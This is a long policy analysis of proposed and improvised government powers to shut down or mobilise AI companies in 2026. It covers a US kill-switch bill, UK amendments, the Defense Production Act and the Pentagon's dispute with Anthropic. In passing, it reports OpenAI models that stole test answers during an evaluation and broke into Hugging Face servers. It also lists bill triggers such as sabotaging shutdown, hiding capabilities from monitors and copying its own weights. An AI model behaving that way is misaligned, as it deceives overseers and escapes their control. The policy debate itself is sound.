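The government did not publish a legal basis either. According to Just Security, it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters dealing with China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. Because the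 order is unpublished, it can't dispel that suspicion, even if the suspicion is false.

If Just Security is right about the statute, no president had to declare an emergency to take two leading AI models off the market.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives both summer episodes as reasons for the bill and says the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. However, the copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July. The sponsors already had the text, and the incident gave them an argument and an audience for it.

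The bill, H.R. 9917, would apply to developers that offer others access to an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users or shut it down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

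The emergency clause gives the power to issue orders to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these is enough:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
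- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

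Only the item about deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm. A Secretary could act on evidence of concealment alone, which is useful if deception is the only warning. But a model that hid something trivial from a monitoring tool would also qualify, so a Secretary who wanted a pretext could easily find one.

In another respect, the clause is narrower than its backers suggest. Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises it for letting the government act on a credible risk. Under the bill, however, credible risk matters only to the graduated responses that companies might have to prepare. An expert's prediction of imminent disaster would not allow the Secretary to order a shutdown.

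After an incident, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance. The Secretary must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

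A company that objects has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration from the same Secretary who issued the order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a petition that gets no answer counts as refused, even if no one has read it. A company that received an order at noon on a Monday and used its full 48 hours could be refused by noon the following Monday.

The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The clause doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary first, and the court could suspend the order under its general powers. Court review is the only independent check in the clause, and its value would depend heavily on how fast the judges acted. A company that defied the order while it waited would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.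 For a business at the bill's revenue threshold, that is nearly fifteen times its average daily revenue from the technology.

### Whether a shutdown order would ever end

The clause sets no expiry date for orders, and the Secretary has no duty to review an order or to lift it once the company has fixed the problem.

The word "proportionate" gives a company grounds to argue that an order is no longer needed. But that argument is hard to use because the time limits all run from the day of the order. If a shutdown made sense in July but no longer did in November, the company would have missed the 60-day limit and would depend on the Secretary's goodwill or some broader kind of lawsuit. The yearly lapse of national emergencies would not help, since the Secretary's power doesn't depend on a declaration. Clinton Rossiter would have objected that the official who starts the emergency measure also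 decides when it stops.

The power could also grow without a vote in Congress. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of the companies and technology it covers within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include national security, the burden on small businesses, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. Regular updates make sense because a threshold in dollars of computing power will go out of date quickly, but they also mean that the official who holds the emergency power helps decide who is subject to it.

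### Whether the July incident would have counted

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both summer episodes, but it isn't clear that the emergency clause would have applied to either. In Anthropic's case, someone had reported a way to bypass a model's safeguards, which is not a covered incident until a system does something as a result.

OpenAI's case is harder because an occurrence counts only if it falls "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is testing in which people try to make a system fail. The exclusion is sensible, because a law that treated every provoked failure as an incident would punish developers for testing their systems. But OpenAI could have argued that everything its models did happened during an internal evaluation.

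The government could have replied that the test did not extend beyond the test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this reply, since it requires a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and that phrase fits a benchmark run well. Judges would have had to settle the question themselves, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has not let them defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

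The bill's loss-of-control scenario also requires a goal that nobody intended. OpenAI's models were trying to solve the test the company had set them, and only their method was unintended. The government could argue that stealing the answers was a separate goal, or rely on the bill's example of a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting. It could not invoke the bill on the basis of deaths or $100 million in damage, because no one reported either.

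The better reading probably covers the break-in at Hugging Face but not the earlier misbehaviour inside OpenAI's test network. That would leave out the events of May and June, when a warning would have been most useful. The sponsors could partly fix this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

### Britain's argument over a switch

British politicians had been debating similar powers since the spring. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, has argued for giving ministers emergency powers over AI companies. The country's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, has no provisions written for AI companies.

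Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs backed it, including the Conservative former science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell. The table compares the American bill with UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

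| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped to compromise a relevant network, and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| What the order can shut down | A company's AI system | A data centre or an AI system it runs |
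| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with steps towards a debate in each House |
| Courts | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | High Court, which can cancel or change enforcement measures and order compensation |
| End date | None | None |
| Preparation | Technical ability to shut down | The same, plus secure communications and regular drills |

Sobel's version sets a higher threshold for harm and involves Parliament sooner. It would also let a data centre resume work after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent a repeat. But ministers would write the details in regulations, and could presumably make the conditions for restarting easy or nearly impossible to meet.

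The British text also seems to exclude unreleased models. It covers AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defines as those available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A research prototype that only its developer can use would not seem to qualify, even if it escaped. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. As drafted, it would help only if the developer had already released the system widely and the system had compromised a network.

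Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, put forward a version in the House of Lords in September and called the powers a "vital safety net". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) suggests that the industry's reaction was not hostile. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea but was more worried that foreign suppliers could switch off services Britain relies on. Three months earlier, the cut-off of Mythos and Fable had shown how an order from Washington could do that.

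The UK government briefly seemed open to a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. On 4 September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or if others developed the same thing abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

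That is a good argument against expecting a British switch to stop an AI system everywhere, but a weaker one against having a switch at all. If an AI agent running in a data centre near Slough were disrupting the electricity grid, shutting down that data centre could help even if copies of the model kept running in Virginia. The argument also has much less force in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

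Ministers then turned to planning and regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI announced work on how government should respond "when AI agents cause serious harm" (Narayan, 2026). The government would need to establish what had gone wrong, contain it and support those affected. Narayan also wanted to find ways to identify and report near misses. Such reporting would have suited OpenAI's June alert better than any shutdown power.

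A week later the government tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment's stated aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the amendment as much broader, giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refused. An American developer could come under the law as a critical supplier because a British energy company used its model.

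Smith complained most about the procedure. The government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which in effect left a single day for debate. She also feared that companies would delay releases in Britain, where 7 percent of model releases already came later than in the United States or not at all. The clause might be wise policy, but the government had turned down an emergency power in September and was asking for a permanent one in October, without claiming any emergency.

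The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still not satisfied. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee acknowledges the Cabinet Office's difficulty, since American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction make most advanced models.

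### China and the American states

China has brought AI into its general system for handling emergencies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country should build systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies. A national emergency plan revised in February 2025 also mentions AI risks.

The Chinese leadership would find it easier than an American president to turn a decision into an order, since the Party can instruct a company without worrying that a court will intervene. No independent institution could force Beijing to withdraw the order later. Detecting an incident could be harder. In the first months of the SARS epidemic in 2002 and 2003, Chinese officials hid cases from the public and from foreign health authorities, and a laboratory or provincial government would be similarly tempted to hide an embarrassing AI incident.

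American states have nearly the opposite strengths. They are well placed to investigate, as Alabama's subpoena shows. Attorneys general in other states asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days, but it does not let that office shut a model down. An attorney general who wanted to stop a system would normally have to persuade a judge, which is slower than a letter from the Commerce Department but leaves a public record.

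States could therefore matter most in the weeks after an incident, by forcing the disclosure of facts that a company or a federal agency would prefer to keep private. H.R. 9917 would partly limit this, because it exempts nonpublic information from state and federal freedom-of-information laws when companies give it to the Secretary.

### Legislating before the emergency

Supporters of emergency powers think it is dangerous for governments to go without them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, and he credits Lieu and Moran with acting "before a crisis forces the question". Supporters argue that if a government waits, the company may have no working way to shut its model down, and officials will use whatever existing statute is available. The June order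 is decent evidence for the claim about officials.

Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll concerns what companies should be able to do, so it provides little evidence about whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown, or for how long.

Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar who writes about AI, argued in October 2026 that fear of catastrophe invites emergency rule before any emergency has happened. On this view, the danger begins before a president signs a declaration, because if officials and the public come to see AI as a disaster waiting to happen, exceptional powers start to seem prudent and nobody has to point to an actual crisis to get them.

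This objection applies only partly to H.R. 9917, which requires an incident that has already happened. But three of its four kinds of incident require no harm, and because an order has no end date, it could long outlast the fear that produced it. The June order fits Frazier's worry better, because the government acted on a reported weakness before anyone had publicly shown that it had led to harm.

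The same order is also evidence against treating Frazier's argument as a reason to pass no law. The US government had no kill switch statute in June, yet it got two models withdrawn within a day or so by sending a private letter. Without legislation, it still used emergency-style power, but with no published reasons and no appeal process designed for the purpose.

It matters, then, whether a new statute would replace these improvised measures or add to them. Lieu's complaint about the awkward use of export law implies that it would replace them. But nothing in the bill makes it the only way to order a shutdown, so a Secretary of Commerce who found its conditions inconvenient could still send another letter.

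The July incident is weaker evidence for shutdown orders than its prominence in the debate suggests. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own servers, and OpenAI switched off the prototype. The failure came earlier, on 27 June, when people with full authority to stop the test looked at an alert and let the test continue. A duty to report near misses, or an outside inspector with access to the logs, might have changed that decision. An emergency order could have changed it only if someone in government had known about the alert.

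## An arms-race scare and wartime mobilization

An AI incident gives officials something to stop. If they instead believe a rival country is about to pull ahead, they have reason to make companies work faster, guard their secrets better and serve the government before other customers. Acting on that belief also requires less proof. A system would have to do something before the government could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act, whereas the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct a company's output once he "deems" this necessary or appropriate for national defence. An intelligence report that a Chinese laboratory had made a breakthrough could be enough, even if it later proved wrong.

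Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, suggested reserving the Defense Production Act's strongest powers for an emergency such as a war or another nation's "AI breakout". Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the US armed forces, wanted policymakers to debate those powers in advance so that they would not discover gaps in the law during a scare. Britain had planned similarly before 1914 with its War Book, which listed what each department would do when war came.

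A frightened government would probably start with contracts, as it does in *AI 2027* and in Aschenbrenner's project, because willing companies are easier to work with. The Act matters most when a company refuses. It can also affect earlier negotiations, since both sides know the government could use it.

### The parts of the Defense Production Act

The Act had seven titles when Congress passed it during the Korean War. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four had allowed the government to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. Titles I, III and VII remain.

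Title I contains the powers of compulsion. A priority order moves the government to the front of a supplier's queue. This is routine, and Baker estimates that the Pentagon uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. Title I also lets the president make a company accept an order it is able to fill, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used allocation since. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that there is no other way to meet the need. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

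Title III lets the government lend money, guarantee loans, subsidize production or promise to buy what a factory makes, but the government can't force anyone to take the money. The powers need not serve a military project. For example, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed using Titles I and III together to obtain AI chips for a publicly owned cloud.

Title VII lets officials survey an industry and subpoena its records. They can also sponsor voluntary agreements, in which competitors work together on a defence problem with some protection from antitrust law, but the president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Trump used almost exactly those words in a June 2026 memorandum, though it concerned munitions, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity,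 supply chains*.

| Power | Computing power | Model weights | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Government work goes first at chip makers and cloud companies | Priority use of models that a company already sells | No power to conscript anyone, because Title I excludes employment contracts |
| Allocation | Could divide chips or data-centre capacity between users | Could set conditions on access to a model; no clear power to take the weights | The same exclusion is likely to apply |
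| Financing | Chip plants, data centres and power supplies | Secure facilities to store them | Only through the projects it pays for |
| Information gathering | Surveys of who owns large computing clusters | Reports on testing, ownership and security | Subpoenas for records and testimony |
| Voluntary agreements | Companies could pool capacity | Companies could share security methods or agree on common limits | Companies could lend staff to a joint effort |

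The government has the least power over individual workers. It can order a company to do a job, but a researcher who dislikes the job can resign. Title VII lets the president bring in outside experts without pay, but only if they agree to come. In *AI 2027*, the White House backs down when OpenBrain's employees protest, and the Act would give it little reason to hold firm.

Because the requisition power expired in 1953, a president in that scenario who wanted to close five AI projects and transfer their computing power would have to rely on the allocation power, which courts have hardly ever examined.

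### Where lawyers disagree

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranked the Act among the most promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI. Lawyers agree much less about whether Title I could force a laboratory to change what it sells.

There is disagreement about whether the government can demand a product that a company doesn't make. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support Baker, because they normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, though the department can direct otherwise.

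It is also unclear what counts as a new product. Suppose the Pentagon wants an existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. It could argue that this is the same model on different terms. The company could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that he expected the government to lose (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

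An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and the company could argue that the order violates the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Because of the criminal penalties, a company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency stay.

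### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act is in force as of 5 December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. One extension ran to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December, when that law's government funding also runs out.

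Another extension of the Act is likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that legislators expected a further stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step on 3 December towards combining a stopgap with the annual defence bill. Either bill could carry the extension.

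If the Act lapses, agencies can't place new priority contracts, but existing ones continue, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained after the 2025 lapse. The power to make voluntary agreements never expires. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War, but President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to give military orders priority. The expiry date is therefore not a firm limit on mobilization.

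Trump has said that the Act and other national security laws already give him the power to rein in AI threats (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Experts in the same report warned that nobody had tested such laws against the most advanced models.

### From a reporting rule to an energy emergency

The government first used the Act on AI companies to gather information. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government their largest training runs, their safety test results, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any model was publicly known to have used at the time. Biden based it on Title VII of the Act and declared no emergency. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports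 in September 2024 but never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The reporting duty is gone, but Rozenshtein points out that the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. He also notes that Republicans had called the reporting requirement overreach, though compulsion under Title I would be far more coercive.

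On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump declared a national energy emergency. The declaration said that demand from "the next generation of technology" would make an inadequate energy supply much worse. It told agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects and to recommend uses of the Defense Production Act. A few days later, Trump told business leaders at Davos that he would use emergency powers to get power plants for AI data centres approved quickly. An April 2025 order on the electricity grid named data centres as a cause of rising demand. The following month, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. That order, issued under the Federal Power Act, could last no more than 90 days, but the department has renewed it repeatedly.

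In April 2026 Trump used Title III for several energy projects. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) recounts, for instance, that he determined natural gas pipelines and storage were essential to national defence. By October the money was reaching a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Title III can be used without a declared emergency, but a declaration can relax its safeguards. For example, the president may then make large loans without the advance notice to Congress that is normally required.

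Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as part of a long pattern in which presidents of both parties have turned a war measure into a general tool for helping favoured industries. The legal definition of national defence has grown and now covers energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. But subsidizing a pipeline doesn't weaken a court or a legislature. The energy emergency is better evidence of how easily officials can describe AI's needs as urgent than of executive aggrandizement.

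### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act to compel an AI company to drop its limits on military use. This is the closest real case to the compulsion that race scenarios describe, although it arose from a dispute over contract terms rather than a sudden report of Chinese progress.

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

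According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to comply.

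Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Lawfare reported that the government had apparently abandoned the idea of using the Act.

The threat may still have helped the Pentagon. Rozenshtein argued at the time that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behaviour. Anthropic did not change its position. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so it is hard to tell whether the threat affected them.

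Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement statutes, neither of which requires a declared emergency. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government and had denied the company a chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also treated the threat to use the Act as evidence against the government, since a company essential to national security can hardly also be a danger to it.

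The D.C. Circuit, however, ruling under the other statute, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted by MeriTalk). On 25 September a panel upheld the designation two to one, finding "ample support" for the government's conclusion about the risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

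Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to hear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

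The courts have therefore restrained the government only in part. Lin's ruling removed the broadest measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems. No judge has ruled on whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. A president who tried to use the Act this way in a real arms-race scare would find almost no case law on the question, and there is a recent sign that some judges give the executive more room when there is fighting abroad.

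### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

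These commitments do not require the companies to build faster or give the government priority. They resemble Biden's 2023 reporting rule more than mobilization, though that rule was based on a statute. Because the commitments do not rest on the Defense Production Act, its expiry would not affect them.

The accord also differs from a voluntary agreement under Title VII, for which the government must consult antitrust officials and publish the text. A Title VII agreement also expires after a fixed period. A private understanding with the White House has none of these requirements, but it also gives companies no special antitrust protection if they coordinate. In a race scare, a president could ask the companies to go further, and they would have to judge how free they were to refuse. They all know what happened to Anthropic in February, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon and is still among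 the six, so refusal does not necessarily end a company's relationship with the government.

### The atomic precedent

The Manhattan Project grew out of an arms-race scare. Refugee physicists feared in 1939 that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt later put the American effort under the army. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

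The fear of Germany proved exaggerated. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German programme was far from building a bomb, but the Manhattan Project carried on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left because he thought the reason for the work had gone, but almost nobody followed him.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, nearly a year after Japan's surrender, made much of the wartime system permanent. The government kept ownership of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Information about making bombs, producing fissionable material or generating nuclear power was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had discovered it, and stayed secret until officials chose to release it. The government investigated people's loyalty before giving them access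 to it. The president had to approve weapons production each year and decided when the armed forces would receive the bombs.

Congress did impose some controls. It rejected a bill that would have given the army a larger role and instead put a civilian commission in charge, with a joint committee of Congress entitled to full information about the commission's work. The result was what this report calls residue, in that elections and courts continued as before, but voters could judge very little of what the government was doing. Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the habits of secrecy spread from the bomb to the rest of the presidency. That claim is harder to prove than the permanence of the secrecy.

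An AI project could leave something similar behind without anyone breaking the law. After a successful crash programme, a president could ask Congress to keep the security clearances, the secrecy around training methods and the rule that one official decides who may use the best models. Each request would have a reasonable security justification, especially if the rival still existed.

In 1945 the government owned the atomic plants, which had no ordinary customers, but AI companies own their models and need to sell them. A law that made all AI research secret would destroy much of their business, so they would lobby hard against it. They would have less reason to resist secrecy limited to model weights and training methods, which they already try to keep from competitors.

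### The steel seizure

The steel seizure case shows a court stopping a president during a war. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, steelworkers were about to strike. Truman feared a shortage of weapons, so on 8 April he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. He reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills the same day. The strike went ahead and lasted 53 days.

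The Court held that the president needed authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the most influential part of the case. Jackson thought a president has the most power when acting with Congress's approval, an uncertain amount when Congress is silent, and the least when acting against its wishes. He placed the steel seizure in the last category.

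*Youngstown* is a serious obstacle to any takeover of an AI project based only on the president's inherent authority. If Trump or a successor sent officials to run a laboratory because China was ahead, the company could point out that the Supreme Court ruled against the president even during the Korean War. The lapse of the requisition power in 1953 would strengthen the company's argument.

But the same reasoning helps a president who can point to a broad statute. An allocation order under Title I would start with Congress's approval, and the dispute would be over whether that approval covered the particular order. The Pentagon's win in September also rested on a statute, in that case one on procurement. *Youngstown* therefore protects companies best against a president who acts without a statute, and American presidents have many statutes they can use.

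The Supreme Court also ruled unusually quickly in 1952, 55 days after the seizure, and the government could return the mills to their owners in much the same condition. Anthropic's cases are still unresolved after nine months. If the government had forced a company to share its weights or merge its research with a competitor's, a court could order the government to stop nine months later, but the competitor's researchers would still know what they had learned.

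### Whether a race ever ends

A technological race has no event that marks the end of the emergency, as the repair of a payment network or the surrender of an army can. Each side hides its best work, so a government that is ahead may not know it. Even if it does know, it can argue for keeping its emergency powers because the rival could catch up. A government that is behind has a stronger argument for keeping them.

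The Manhattan Project supports this claim, since it continued after its original rival had dropped out. So does the emergency that Truman declared in December 1950 over the Korean War and the threat of communist expansion. The fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, but the declaration kept its legal effect until 1978. AI could also be harder to monitor than older weapons. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what is running inside it. A company's released models give outsiders some idea of its abilities, but not of what it is holding back.

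Better information can end a scare. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which meant that the United States was ahead. The build-up continued after the scare ended, and the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Yet the whole episode took place under ordinary budgets and elections, which suggests that a prolonged arms race can sustain high spending without leading to emergency rule.

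A race can also end by agreement, if each side can check the other's compliance. *AI 2040* proposes a verified deal between the United States and China, partly to provide the end point that the race lacks. Without verification, a treaty might not reassure anyone, because each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

The claim is therefore right about the trigger but too strong about the powers. A legislature can set an end date for a power even when nobody can identify the end of a race. The Defense Production Act has had an end date since 1950. Congress has renewed the act more than 50 times, but the end date has not always been a formality. In 1953, Congress used the renewal to drop the harshest titles, including requisition and wage control, while keeping those that companies and agencies found more tolerable.

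Defenders of mobilization can also argue that most of it is ordinary industrial policy. Congress approves the money, and has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year. Companies generally welcome loans and guaranteed purchases. Subsidizing chip factories out of fear of China's progress is much like subsidizing any other industry the government considers strategic, and voters can reverse the policy. This argument is a good defence of Title III but a weaker one of compulsory allocation, where a company's objection may not be heard until after the damage is done.

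A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the DPA to 2031 but would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days (US House of Representatives, 2026). That limit would be valuable in an arms race because the controls would expire even if the race continued.

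Requiring a declared emergency could have the opposite of its intended effect. A president who wanted priority for military AI orders would have a new reason to declare an emergency, and the National Emergencies Act does not define the term. Because the Pentagon uses Title I so often, presidents might keep a declaration permanently in force just to maintain normal purchasing. Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that the framers probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

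The best historical evidence for supporters of mobilization is that the United States lifted its economic controls after World War II. From January 1942, the War Production Board decided what American manufacturers could make, and it stopped the production of civilian cars altogether. It revoked most of its orders within weeks of Japan's surrender and closed in early November 1945. Most price controls ended in November 1946, and sugar rationing ended in 1947. The economy returned almost fully to peacetime rules, after far more government control than anyone has proposed for AI.

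However, that war had a clear end, and production controls annoyed nearly everyone, since drivers wanted cars and manufacturers wanted to sell them. Atomic secrecy also began during that war but became permanent. Few voters felt its effects, and those who knew what it covered were often forbidden to discuss it.

Emergency powers might divide in a similar way after an AI mobilization. Hospitals, banks and software companies would notice at once if the government took away their computing power, and they would press to get it back. Fewer people would oppose clearance requirements for researchers, secret evaluations or an official's power to choose who may use the best model, and those who did would find it harder to show that the race no longer justified these measures.

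## Mass unemployment as the trigger

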